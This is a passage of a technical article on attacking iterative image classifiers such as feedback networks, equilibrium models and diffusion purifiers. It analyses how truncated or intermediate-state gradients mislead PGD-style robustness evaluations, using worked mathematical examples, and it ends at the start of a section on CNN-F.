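# Attacking truncated unrolls and intermediate states of iterative image classifiers

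## Iterative classifiers and the ways an attack can depart from the full loop

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Most neural networks compute those scores in one pass through a stack of layers. A smaller family, iterative classifiers, repeatedly updates an internal state and produces the scores only after some number of rounds. Designers build classifiers this way to save memory, to imitate feedback connections in the visual cortex, or to remove deliberate tampering from an image before classifying it. Many of them also claim that the repetition makes the classifier harder to fool. Testing that claim requires an attack that can handle the repetition, and attackers often simplify the repetition to make the attack practical to run.

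In symbols, the classifier begins with a starting state $z_0$ and computes

$$z_{n+1} = f(z_n; x), \qquad n = 0, 1, \dots, T-1,$$

where $x$ is the image and $f$ is the update. This repetition is the defense loop, $T$ is its number of iterations, and $z_n$ is the iterate, or intermediate state, after $n$ of them. A readout $g$ turns a state into class scores. Usually the readout takes the last state $z_T$, though some systems average over several states or pick one by a rule. The $x$ inside $f$ stands for input injection, which means that the image enters every iteration. Other loops have none: the image determines $z_0$, and from then on the update works on the state alone.

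### Four kinds of system

A feedback network has connections that run from later layers back to earlier ones. Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020) built one called CNN-F in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*. A few convolutional layers encode the image as a feature map $h_0$, and the image enters the computation only through $h_0$. The remaining layers compute a first set of class scores. A generative pathway then works backward from those scores to produce its own version of the feature map, $g_{n+1}$. The network shifts its features part of the way toward that version, $h_{n+1} = h_n + \eta\,(g_{n+1} - h_n)$, and classifies again. Huang and colleagues tried two readouts, the scores of the last iteration and the average over all iterations.

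Deep equilibrium models correspond to applying $f$ infinitely many times. If $f$ is contractive, meaning that it brings any two states closer together, the iterates approach a fixed point $z^* = f(z^*; x)$, which further iterations leave unchanged. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) proposed solving for $z^*$ directly and using it as the last hidden state of an infinitely deep network. In practice, a numerical solver stops after finitely many steps, and that number corresponds to $T$. The image enters at every step. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (Yang, Pang and Liu, 2023) points out that, for general equilibrium models, nothing guarantees that a fixed point exists or that the solver reaches it.

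A diffusion purifier cleans the image, and an ordinary classifier then labels it. The best-known example is DiffPure, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022). It adds enough random noise to mask small adversarial changes, then removes the noise step by step with a diffusion model, a network trained to denoise images. The state is an image, and the result is random. A schedule sets how much noise should remain after each step, so the update $f_n$ is different each time. The loop is $z_{n+1} = f_n(z_n)$, with no input injection.

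Early-exit networks are loops only in a loose sense, because their successive stages have different weights. *Triple Wins* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds side branches, each with its own output, to standard networks. At each exit, the network computes the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which measures how undecided the prediction is, and stops if the entropy is below a threshold. The amount of computation therefore depends on the image, with easy images exiting early and hard ones running to the end. Here too, an attacker can choose among several predictions, but the system will use only one of them.

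### Attacks and how researchers score them

An adversarial example is an image $x'$ that is close to a real image $x$ but that the classifier mislabels. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studies such images in the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the complete defense, but not the random draws made at test time. The most common measure of closeness is the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the largest change to any single color value. Image files store color values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range, which a viewer will rarely notice. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a newer diffusion purifier, still uses this budget on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

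The usual way to search within the budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$x^{(s+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(s)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L\big(x^{(s)}, y\big)\Big).$$

Here $L$ is a loss that grows as the classifier's scores move away from the true label $y$. The sign keeps only the direction in which to shift each color value, $\alpha$ is the size of the shift, and $\Pi$ clips the result back into the budget. With $\alpha$ at 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a value that moves the same way every time reaches its limit after four steps. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and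 *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. The argument assumes that the attacker has a usable gradient of the deployed loss, which is often untrue for an iterative classifier.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the system still classifies correctly under a specified attack. It is an upper bound on true robustness because a better attack might succeed where this one failed, so a careless attack makes a defense look more robust than it is. An adversarial image transfers when it is made against one computation and also fools another. Here, the two computations are usually a shortened loop and the full one.

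For a randomized defense, the gradient from a single run depends on that run's noise as well as the image. Expectation over transformation (EOT) instead averages the gradient over several runs. This average estimates the gradient of the classifier's expected output, because $\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_t[h(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla h(t(x))]$, where $t$ is a random transformation and $h$ is the classifier.

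Some components have no usable derivative at all. Athalye and colleagues devised the backward pass differentiable approximation, BPDA, for these cases. The attacker runs the real defense forward and puts a differentiable stand-in in its place on the backward pass only. For a purifier $p$ that returns nearly the image it received, the identity function will often do:

$$\nabla_x h(p(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x h(x)\big|_{x=p(\hat x)}.$$

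The attacker purifies the image, computes the plain classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies that gradient to the original. Each step goes in only roughly the right direction, so the attack usually needs more steps.

Gradient masking occurs when a defense's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial images exist. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes: operations with missing or incorrect derivatives, randomness, and computation so deep that gradients explode or vanish. A single defense loop can combine them. The researchers re-examined nine defenses from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on such effects. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

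### The attacker's steps and the defense's iterations

Both the attack and the classifier are iterative, and papers use "iterations" for both. The index $s$ in the PGD formula counts revisions of the image, while $n$ counts updates of the state inside one evaluation of the classifier. Each revision requires a complete run of the classifier's loop, followed by a backward pass through it.

In some experiments in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) used 200 PGD steps, with 20 random runs per step, against a purifier with five denoising steps. This takes 200 × 20 × 5 = 20,000 evaluations of the denoising network per image, not counting the backward passes. Iteration counts in the literature can be confusing because some describe the classifier and others the attack. In "CNN-F-5 against PGD-40", a pairing from Huang and colleagues, the 5 is the number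 of feedback iterations in training and the 40 is the number of PGD steps in the attack. The "50 BPDA iterations" in *TARO* are also attack iterations.

Taking too few PGD steps makes the attacker's search of the right function less effective, whereas changing the number of defense iterations changes the function being searched, and taking more PGD steps does not restore the original.

### Four departures

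A full-loop attack puts its loss on the deployed output and carries the gradient through all $T$ iterations to the pixels. Attackers have four common ways of doing less:

| Departure | Forward computation | Loss on | Gradient passes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward truncation | All $T$ iterations | The deployed output | The last $k$ iterations |
| Forward truncation | The first $k$ iterations | The output of the shortened loop | All $k$ iterations |
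| Coarse-step surrogate | The same total process in fewer, larger steps | The surrogate's output | All of the surrogate's steps |
| Intermediate loss | The loop at least as far as a chosen state or exit | The scores at that state or exit, or an average over several | The iterations that lead there |

In each case the attacker afterwards tests the finished image on the deployed system.

One clear example of backward truncation is the "phantom gradient" for equilibrium models, which Yang and colleagues describe. It takes the solver's final state, applies the update $k$ more times, and differentiates through only those $k$ applications. This requires input injection, meaning that the image is fed into every update. If the image enters only at the start, the last $k$ iterations contain no path back to the pixels, and the attacker has to approximate the missing part of the gradient, as in BPDA.

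Huang and colleagues' "first" attack on CNN-F is the most extreme form of forward truncation, since it targets the scores from the initial pass, before any feedback has run. Lee and Kim's surrogate for DiffPure adds as much noise as the real purifier but removes it in fewer steps, so the attacker can differentiate through them directly. Hu and colleagues put the loss on one exit or on the average over all exits, and warn that an image made against one exit may not fool another.

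Forward truncation and an intermediate loss can be the same attack. Suppose that every iteration applies the same update $f$ and that the same readout $g$ classifies every state. The state $z_n$ depends only on $x$, $z_0$ and $n$ applications of $f$, so the loss $L(g(z_n), y)$ is the same function of the image whether the loop stops at $n$ or continues to $T$. The gradient is therefore the same, and PGD from the same starting point produces the same adversarial image. Equilibrium models come close to this case. Yang and colleagues note that $z_n$ and $z^*$ have the same shape, so the classifier's final layer can take either as input.

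Both conditions matter. If the readout averages the scores of all iterations, a loop halted at $n$ returns the average of the scores so far, so an attack on $z_n$ alone does not target the halted loop's output. In an early-exit network, each exit has its own readout, so attacking exit $n$ is equivalent to attacking the network cut off at that exit only if the cut-off network keeps that exit's classifier.

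A diffusion purifier violates the condition on the update. If a purifier that removes its noise in 100 scheduled steps is stopped after 10, most of the noise is still in the image. Nie and colleagues write that the noisy image at the start of denoising "contains additional noise and cannot be directly classified", and 10 small steps do little to change that. A purifier set up to run in 10 steps covers the whole noise range in larger jumps and ends with a clean image. "Attacking the purifier at 10 steps" could refer to either computation, and their gradients are quite different.

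### Why attackers depart from the full loop

Memory is the most common reason. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, needs the intermediate results of every iteration. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that $K$ iterations of an update with $L$ layers are equivalent to a network of $K \times L$ layers with shared weights, and that differentiating through them takes memory proportional to $K$. Nie and colleagues found the same linear growth in DiffPure. Equilibrium models avoid it through implicit differentiation, which computes the gradient from a linear equation at the fixed point without storing the intermediate iterations. Gradient checkpointing, a more general remedy, stores only a few states and recomputes the others during the backward pass. This takes longer, but it often lets an attacker with limited memory compute the full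 gradient. *ADBM* (2024), a paper on another diffusion purifier, reports that earlier researchers obtained DiffPure's full gradient this way.

Depth causes a different problem, because a gradient that passes through many iterations is a product of many factors and can shrink to almost nothing or grow without limit. The PixelDefend paper, which proposes a purifier that adjusts an image toward higher probability under a generative model, dismissed end-to-end attacks for this reason and because of the computation they require. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating through the unrolled computation and reduced accuracy to 9%, compared with the 46% claimed in the PixelDefend paper.

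An attacker must approximate the gradient of a non-differentiable operation even when the loop is short. CNN-F chooses how to activate each feature based on the sign of the feedback signal, and the sign function has no useful derivative. With an equilibrium model, the difficulty is that the solver returns only the final state, not the steps that led to it. Yang and colleagues call standard attacks on these models "gray-box" because the gradient doesn't use the intermediate states.

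Some attacks depart from the full loop without needing to. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) re-examined a defense whose purifier adds a correction from a neural network to the image a few times. The defense's designers reported BPDA with the identity as the strongest attack, although every operation in the loop was differentiable and the true gradient was therefore available.

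### A wrong gradient and a wrong objective

The departures introduce two different errors. With backward truncation and BPDA, the attacker evaluates the deployed loss on the deployed loop but uses an inaccurate gradient to increase it. With forward truncation and intermediate losses, an attacker who differentiates exactly has the correct gradient and can increase the chosen objective efficiently, but the deployed system does not use that objective.

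An attacker with a bad gradient can see that the deployed loss isn't rising and respond with more steps, more averaging or a better stand-in. With a mismatched objective, the loss may rise as expected and the attack may fool the shortened loop on every image, so the failure appears only when the images are transferred to the full loop. Extra steps may only fit the images more tightly to the shortened loop.

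The coarse-step surrogate falls between these cases. Lee and Kim present its gradient as an approximation to the gradient of the full purifier, and *ADBM* criticizes it for not being the full gradient. It is the exact gradient of a similar objective, and its usefulness to the attacker depends on how closely the surrogate's output matches the full purifier's. An attack can also be inexact in both its objective and its gradient, as when Yang and colleagues attack intermediate states of equilibrium models with estimated gradients.

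Neither an error in the objective nor an error in the gradient is always worse. Athalye and colleagues have evidence that the error in the objective can be worse. When they used the stand-in on the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack became many times less effective against one defense and completely ineffective against PixelDefend. If the stand-in is the identity, this change means attacking the classifier without the purifier, which is a forward truncation to zero iterations. Evidence from CNN-F with standard training suggests the opposite. Huang and colleagues found that the end-to-end attack was weaker than the attack on the first pass, and they attributed this to the approximated derivatives and the depth of the unrolled network.

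## What a truncated gradient leaves out

With backward truncation, the attacker still uses the deployed loss but computes only part of its gradient. How much this weakens the attack depends on the update $f$, on where the image enters the loop, and on whether the missing part of the gradient agrees in sign with the remaining part.

### The gradient as a sum over iterations

Let $A_t$ be the derivative of $f$ with respect to the state, and $B_t$ its derivative with respect to the image, both taken at $z_t$. $A_t$ describes how a small change in $z_t$ alters the next state. $B_t$ describes how a small change in the image alters the next state directly, through input injection. The chain rule applied to $z_{t+1} = f(z_t; x)$ gives

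$$\frac{dz_{t+1}}{dx} = A_t\,\frac{dz_t}{dx} + B_t .$$

Substituting this equation into itself, from the last iteration back to the first, turns the derivative of the final state into a sum:

$$\frac{dz_T}{dx} = \underbrace{\sum_{t=T-k}^{T-1} A_{T-1}\cdots A_{t+1}B_t}_{\text{kept}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{T-k-1} A_{T-1}\cdots A_{t+1}B_t \;+\; A_{T-1}\cdots A_0\,\frac{dz_0}{dx}}_{\text{omitted}} .$$

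Each term in the sums accounts for one route from the pixels to the output, in which the image enters at iteration $t$ and its effect passes through every later update. The term for $t = T-1$ is $B_{T-1}$ alone, because no update follows it. The very last term covers the image's influence on the starting state. To get the gradient of the loss, the attacker left-multiplies the whole expression by $v$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_T$.

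Backpropagation collects these terms starting from the output. An attacker who stops after $k$ iterations has the $k$ most recent routes and none of the older ones. The omitted terms also add up to something simple:

$$E_k = A_{T-1}\cdots A_{T-k}\,\frac{dz_{T-k}}{dx}.$$

Truncation therefore amounts to treating $z_{T-k}$ as a constant, as if the image had played no part in producing it.

### How large the omitted part can be

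Suppose that every $A_t$ has norm at most $\rho < 1$, so that each update shrinks any small change in the state by at least that factor. Suppose also that every $B_t$ has norm at most $M$ and that $dz_0/dx$ has norm at most $D_0$. The omitted part contains at least $k$ factors of $A$ in every term, and the geometric series gives

$$\|E_k\| \;\le\; \frac{M\rho^k}{1-\rho} + \rho^T D_0 .$$

The first part of the bound shrinks like $\rho^k$. Bringing $\rho^k$ below 1% takes seven iterations at $\rho = 0.5$ and 44 at $\rho = 0.9$. The loop's length $T$ appears only in the starting-state term, which is negligible in a long contractive loop. By this bound, a $k$ that is good enough for a 50-iteration loop is also good enough for a 500-iteration one.

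Measurements on language models agree with this last point. In *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?*, Merin (2026) studied nine models that run one block of layers repeatedly, and computed the size of the omitted gradient relative to the full one for every $k$. On the three models that Merin ran at several lengths, going from 32 to 64 loops changed this ratio by at most about 0.03. The differences between models were far larger. Keeping the last four loops omitted 62% of the gradient in the model Huginn, run for 32 loops, and 1.5% in a small model that Merin had converted to an eight-loop design. These are gradients with respect to the network's weights. An attacker uses the same backward signal, $v A_{T-1}\cdots A_{t+1}$, but multiplies it by $B_t$, so the percentages don't carry over to images.

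If some of the norms reach 1 or more, the bound no longer applies, because the product of many $A$'s may grow and the oldest routes may then contribute the most. For example, if the loop $z_{t+1} = 1.1z_t + x$, whose state is a single number, starts at zero and runs for 50 iterations, the full derivative is about 1,164, and the last five iterations contribute 6.1 of it, or 0.5%. Ouro, a four-loop model in Merin's set, behaves similarly. Its backward signal grows as it passes back through the loops, so keeping two of the four omits 81% of the gradient.

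Truncation can lose little even when the norm is above 1. Aicher, Foti and Fox (2019), in *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias*, describe a linear loop whose matrix $W$ satisfies $W^k = 0$. The norm of $W$ can be arbitrarily large, but an earlier change vanishes after $k$ iterations, so truncating there loses nothing. They replace the strict condition with a weaker one, that the backward signal shrinks geometrically on average once it is more than some number of iterations from the output, and still obtain a geometric bound. The strict condition would have been useless in Merin's measurements, where one loop could stretch a change by a factor of up to about 14 in Huginn and about 30 in another model, although the backward signal shrank in both.

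### Loops that receive the image only once

Diffusion purifiers and CNN-F have no input injection. Every $B_t$ is then zero, and the sum collapses to its last term:

$$\frac{dz_T}{dx} = A_{T-1}\cdots A_0\,\frac{dz_0}{dx}.$$

The truncated gradient omits that term for every $k$ below $T$, so it is exactly zero whether the attacker differentiates through one iteration or all but one. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves the image where it started, and the measured robust accuracy is close to the clean accuracy without the defense having caused it.

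An attacker who can't afford the whole product has to put something in place of the missing part. One option is BPDA applied to the early iterations only:

$$\nabla_x L \approx v\,A_{T-1}\cdots A_{T-k}\; S\; \frac{dz_0}{dx},$$

where $S$ stands in for $A_{T-k-1}\cdots A_0$. Choosing the identity for $S$ means assuming that the early iterations pass small changes through unaltered. This can be reasonable when each update moves the state only part of the way toward a new value, $f(z) = z + \eta\,(r(z) - z)$. The derivative is then $(1-\eta)I + \eta\,r'(z)$, and if $r$ responds only weakly to $z$, the product of many such matrices is close to a multiple of the identity. The stand-in gets the direction right and only the length wrong. If $r$ responds strongly, the product may also rotate or reverse the change, which the identity can't reproduce. Another option is a coarse-step surrogate, as in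 attacks on diffusion purifiers.

The $\rho^k$ bound doesn't help with loops that lack input injection. If $f$ is contractive and doesn't depend on $x$, the state converges to the same fixed point for every image, so every image eventually gets the same scores. At $\rho = 0.9$, at most about 0.5% of a change in the starting state survives 50 iterations. A useful classifier without injection must therefore preserve some differences between starting states, and its early iterations can't all be negligible. With injection, the effect of the starting state can fade while the result still depends on the image.

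### A loop with two rates

Even in a contractive loop with input injection, the truncated gradient may point the wrong way. The bound limits the size of the omitted part, but large contributions to the full gradient may cancel and leave it just as small.

Consider a loop whose state consists of two numbers, both starting at zero, and whose "image" is a single pixel value $x$:

$$a_{t+1} = 0.9\,a_t + x, \qquad b_{t+1} = 0.1\,b_t + x .$$

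The loop runs for $T = 50$ iterations, and the attacker wants to increase $a_T - 5b_T$. Here $A_t$ is always the diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.1, so its norm is 0.9, and $B_t$ is always $(1, 1)$. Differentiating through the last $k$ iterations gives

$$D_k = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} 0.9^j - 5\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} 0.1^j = 10\,(1-0.9^k) - \tfrac{50}{9}\,(1-0.1^k).$$

| Iterations kept, $k$ | Part from $a_T$ | Part from $-5b_T$ | Derivative |
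|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −5.00 | −4.00 |
| 5 | 4.10 | −5.56 | −1.46 |
| 7 | 5.22 | −5.56 | −0.34 |
| 8 | 5.70 | −5.56 | +0.14 |
| 27 | 9.42 | −5.56 | +3.86 |
| 50 (all) | 9.95 | −5.56 | +4.39 |

Increasing $x$ raises the objective, by 4.39 for each unit. An attacker who keeps seven iterations or fewer concludes the opposite and decreases $x$.

Nearly all of $b$'s dependence on $x$ comes from the last iteration or two, whereas $a$ accumulates its dependence over dozens. In a long loop, if a component decays by a factor of $r$ per iteration, truncating the gradient to the last $k$ iterations keeps about $1 - r^k$ of that component's contribution. At $k = 1$, that is 90% for $b$ and 10% for $a$. Truncation therefore gives $b$ too much weight relative to $a$, and because the two push the objective in opposite directions, the truncated gradient has the wrong sign.

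The norm bound holds for every $k$. For this objective it limits the omitted derivative to about $72 \times 0.9^k$, which first drops below 4.39 at $k = 27$. The bound therefore guarantees the correct sign from $k = 27$ onward, although the sign is already correct from $k = 8$. It would still become correct at $k = 8$ if the loop ran for 500 iterations, because $D_k$ doesn't depend on $T$.

Tallec and Ollivier (2017), in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, built a larger example of the same kind to show how truncation can make training fail. In a row of 23 units, each unit keeps half its value at every step and adds half of its right-hand neighbor's, so signals move leftward. A parameter pushes the 10 leftmost units up and the 13 rightmost ones down, and it is trained to bring the leftmost unit to a target value. The upward pushes reach that unit first, but the downward ones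 eventually outweigh them. Training with truncated gradients diverged even when the truncation length was well above the time a signal needs to cross the row, and it converged only at the longest length they tried, 200 steps. Tallec and Ollivier attribute the divergence to a gradient estimate with the wrong sign and note that a smaller learning rate would not fix it. In an earlier version of the example, in *Unbiased Online Recurrent Optimization* (2017), the parameter ended up "exploding in the wrong direction". Both papers fit a parameter, but the two-rate loop fails for the same reason with a pixel in the parameter's place.

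### Why length is harmless and sign is not

PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's derivative, so multiplying the derivatives by positive numbers leaves the step unchanged, even if the number differs from pixel to pixel. In the two-rate loop at $k = 8$, the truncated derivative is 0.14 and the full derivative is 4.39, an error of 97%, but both give the same step. The same is true of the growing loop $z_{t+1} = 1.1z_t + x$, where the last five iterations supply only 0.5% of the derivative but have the correct sign.

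At $k = 7$, the error is only slightly larger, 108%, but the attack fails completely. PGD drives $x$ to the lower edge of the allowed range. With a budget of 8/255, the objective falls by about 0.14, when it could have risen by that much. Because the loop is linear, the truncated derivative is −0.34 everywhere, so more steps or new random starting points won't change the result.

Real images have thousands of pixels, and truncation may flip some signs and not others. If $g$ is the full gradient and $g_k$ the truncated one, a small sign step changes the deployed loss by approximately

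$$\alpha \sum_i g_i\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{k,i}) = \alpha\Big(\sum_{\text{signs agree}} |g_i| \;-\; \sum_{\text{signs differ}} |g_i|\Big).$$

A sign step moves every pixel by the same amount, so wrong signs at many pixels that each hardly affect the loss can outweigh correct signs at a few important ones. Suppose the full gradient is 10 at one pixel and 1 at each of twenty others, and truncation leaves the 10 alone but turns each 1 into −0.1. The omitted part has 45% of the full gradient's Euclidean norm. A step proportional to the truncated gradient $g_k$ would still increase the loss, but a sign step would decrease it, because it adds 10 at the first pixel and subtracts 20 across the others.

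Guarantees for truncated training therefore don't transfer directly to PGD. Aicher, Foti and Fox prove a typical one: if the relative error of the average gradient stays below some $\delta < 1$, ordinary stochastic gradient descent still converges, with a bound larger by a factor of $1/(1-\delta)$. A sign step needs a different condition. A pixel's sign can flip only if the omitted part of its derivative is at least as large in absolute value as the full derivative. The step therefore raises the loss, to first order, whenever the absolute values of the omitted part sum to less than half those of the full gradient. This condition is far from necessary, as the two-rate loop at $k = 8$ shows.

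Some training evidence also suggests that shortening a gradient matters less than changing its direction. Merin used the Adam optimizer, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. This removes a consistent change of scale, much as taking the gradient's sign does. Merin altered one model's loop so that keeping a single iteration omitted 65% of the gradient instead of 36%. A curve fitted to another model predicted that truncation would now lose 5–8% of the benefit of training the loop, but it lost about 1% at most. Merin proposed after the experiment that the alteration had mostly shortened the truncated gradient without changing its direction. Support for this explanation is thin, because on two further models a prediction based on the gradient's direction after Adam's rescaling did worse than a rule that used only $k$.

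The gradient's length sometimes matters in an attack. With EOT, a run whose gradient is far too long can dominate the average. Also, a gradient that shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero no longer has a sign.

### Forward truncation in linear and nonlinear loops

An attacker could also halt the two-rate loop after $k$ iterations and maximize $a_k - 5b_k$. The derivative of that objective is again $D_k$, because the first $k$ updates have the same $A$ and $B$ as the last $k$ and the starting state doesn't depend on $x$. Both truncations fail for $k$ up to 7, but the attacker sees the objective fall while PGD runs only with backward truncation.

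In a nonlinear loop, $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the state, so their values differ between the two truncations. Forward truncation takes the loop's derivatives at $z_0, \dots, z_{k-1}$ and the loss derivative at $z_k$, while backward truncation takes the loop's derivatives at $z_{T-k}, \dots, z_{T-1}$ and the loss derivative at $z_T$. Forward truncation also includes the image's effect on the starting state, so it can give a usable gradient in a loop without input injection, where backward truncation gives zero.

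Forward and backward truncation can even give gradients with opposite signs at the same $k$. One example is $z_{t+1} = x - z_t^2$ with $z_0 = 0$ and $x = 0.55$. The state oscillates (0.55, 0.25, 0.49, 0.31, …) and settles near 0.394. After 50 iterations, the full derivative of the state with respect to $x$ is +0.56. Forward truncation, which halts the loop after two iterations, gives $z_2 = x - x^2$, whose derivative is $1 - 2x = -0.10$. Backward truncation, which runs all 50 and differentiates through the last two, gives $1 - 2 \times 0.394 = +0.21$. An attacker trying to increase the final state would move $x$ in the right direction only with backward truncation.

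Backward truncation does better in this example because only the later states have settled. Where an early state is close to the final one, the two sets of derivatives are close too. But being close to the fixed point at iteration $k$ doesn't guarantee an accurate forward-truncated derivative, which still includes terms from the earlier, unsettled states.

### What the theory of truncated training guarantees

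Most of the theory comes from bilevel optimization, in which one optimization problem contains another. An inner procedure adjusts a model's weights for $T$ steps. An outer procedure then adjusts settings such as regularization strength, using the derivative of the trained weights with respect to those settings. The inner procedure corresponds to the defense loop, the settings to the image, and the outer procedure to the attacker's search.

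Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, analyzed the case where the inner procedure is gradient descent with step size $\gamma$. If the inner objective curves upward everywhere with curvature at least $\alpha$ (here a curvature, not PGD's step size), and the steps are small enough, then $\rho = 1 - \gamma\alpha$, and the error from keeping the last $K$ steps is at most

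$$\frac{(1-\gamma\alpha)^K}{\gamma\alpha}\,\|v\|\,M ,$$

which is the earlier bound in other letters. If the curvature condition holds only near the last few states, their bound gains a factor of $2^{T-K+1}$ in place of $1/\gamma\alpha$. With $T = 50$ and $K = 10$ that is about two trillion, so in practice the guarantee is empty unless the whole trajectory behaves well.

The result for well-behaved loops is now standard. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) restates it and uses the usual name for the case $K = 1$, Jacobian-free backpropagation, which needs no $A_t$. *One-step differentiation of iterative algorithms* (2023) derives the general case from $K = 1$ by treating $K$ updates with contraction factor $\rho$ as a single update with factor $\rho^K$. Differentiating through that single update is accurate when $\rho^K$ is small.

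Shaban and colleagues also prove a stronger theorem. Under further conditions, the truncated gradient has a positive inner product with the full one for every $K \ge 1$, provided that $T$ is large enough and the steps are small enough. One of these conditions is that the settings can move the state in every direction, which means that $B_t$ has full rank on the state side. The two-rate loop fails this condition because its one pixel can't change $a$ and $b$ independently, so it isn't a counterexample, even though it is equivalent to gradient descent on a well-behaved quadratic. If $a$ and $b$ each had their own pixel, the derivative at $k = 1$ would be $(1, -5)$ and the full one $(9.95, -5.56)$, so both signs would be right. Image classifiers will often fail the full-rank condition too. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so $B_t$ can't have full rank if the state has more components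 than that.

Their experiments also contain violations. On a problem built from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the gradient truncated to one step sometimes had a negative inner product with the full gradient. The final test accuracy was still 34.4%, compared with 34.7% for full backpropagation. In a one-shot learning task with handwritten characters and 50 inner-loop steps, the omitted share fell exponentially with $K$ only when the inner objective included regularization.

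The handwriting task also compares the two truncations directly. After 15,000 outer updates, running all 50 inner steps and differentiating through only the last one gave 97.7% accuracy, while running a single inner step and differentiating through it gave 96.6%. The incomplete gradient of the intended objective therefore worked modestly better here. However, the outer procedure was training a model, and its thousands of noisy updates could average out mistakes. An attacker usually has far fewer steps and a tight perturbation budget around one image.

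### When dropping early iterations helps

So far, every omitted term has counted as a loss. In some problems, however, leaving out the early iterations makes a derivative more accurate.

The effect of truncation depends on which derivative one wants. In bilevel optimization, people often want the derivative of the exact solution, the fixed point $z^*(x)$, and run the loop only because they have no formula for the solution. Differentiating through the whole loop eventually approaches that derivative, but not always steadily. In *The Curse of Unrolling*, Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022) proved for quadratic problems that the derivative can get worse for many iterations while the solution improves. With gradient descent at its fastest step size, this initial phase can last for a number of iterations proportional to the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest.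 Smaller steps avoid this phase but converge more slowly.

Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, extended the analysis beyond quadratics in February 2026. They assume that $f$ is smooth and contractive in the state everywhere, with one factor $\rho < 1$, that its derivatives $A$ and $B$ change at a limited rate as the state changes, and that $B$ is bounded. Under these assumptions, the error of the fully unrolled derivative after $T$ iterations is at most

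$$\rho^T \dot e_0 + T\rho^{T-1}\,\Gamma e_0 ,$$

where $\dot e_0$ is the initial error of the derivative, $e_0$ is the initial distance of the state from the fixed point, and $\Gamma$ grows with the rate at which $A$ and $B$ change.

The factor $T$ in the second term causes the trouble. At iteration $i$, the loop evaluates $A$ and $B$ at a state up to $\rho^i e_0$ away from the fixed point, which introduces an error of that order. The remaining iterations shrink this error by $\rho^{T-1-i}$. Earlier errors start larger but shrink more, so all $T$ errors have the same final bound, proportional to $\rho^{T-1}$, and adding them gives the factor $T$. At $\rho = 0.9$, $T\rho^{T-1}$ rises from 1 at one iteration to almost 3.9 at nine or ten before it declines.

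If the first $T-k$ iterations run without differentiation, the bound becomes

$$\rho^k \dot e_0 + k\rho^{T-1}\,\Gamma e_0 .$$

Truncation improves the second term of the bound, because only $k$ errors enter it, but makes the first worse. Truncation helps if the derivatives change quickly or the loop starts far from its fixed point. In a linear loop such as the two-rate example, $\Gamma$ is zero, so truncation doesn't improve the bound.

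Mehmood and colleagues tested the idea on least-squares problems of different sizes, solved by gradient descent, and used the computation saved on the backward pass to run more forward iterations. For example, if differentiating an iteration takes three times as much computation as running it, reducing the differentiated iterations from 500 to 400 frees enough computation for 800 forward iterations in total. On the slowest-converging problems, dropping 80% of the original derivative iterations, the largest share they tried, worked best. Truncation didn't help with small step sizes because the derivative's error had barely grown. They caution that the global assumptions may fail in practice and that the theory optimizes an upper bound on the error rather than the error itself.

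These results concern derivatives of solution maps. Neither paper tests an adversarial attack, and for an attacker the difference between $z^*$ and $z_T$ can be decisive. Suppose the loop $z_{t+1} = x - z_t^2$ stops at $T = 6$, again with $x = 0.55$. The derivative of the fixed point is 0.56. Unrolling all six iterations gives 0.08, while keeping only the last three gives 0.66, which is much closer to the fixed-point derivative. But if the deployed classifier stops at six iterations, its output changes locally at a rate of 0.08 per unit of $x$. The truncated gradient happens to have the right sign, but it is about eight times too large. For a classifier with a fixed $T$, the full unroll is the exact gradient by definition, so no truncation can describe the local behavior of the deployed loss more accurately.

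The attacker also cannot spend the saved computation on more forward iterations, because the defender has fixed $T$. The theory applies more directly to classifiers that run until the state has settled, because $z_T$ and $z^*$ are then nearly the same function of the image. Equilibrium models are designed to run until the state settles, and phantom gradients rely on this.

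## Attacking the first pass of a feedback network

The "first" attack on CNN-F removes the feedback, leaving an ordinary convolutional network that is easy to differentiate. In most of Huang and colleagues' experiments, images made against this network fooled the full CNN-F more often than images made with gradients through the whole feedback loop. They ran both attacks on the same networks, once with backpropagation and once without derivatives, so their results help separate the effect of a mismatched objective from that of a bad gradient.

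### How CNN-F reaches its answer

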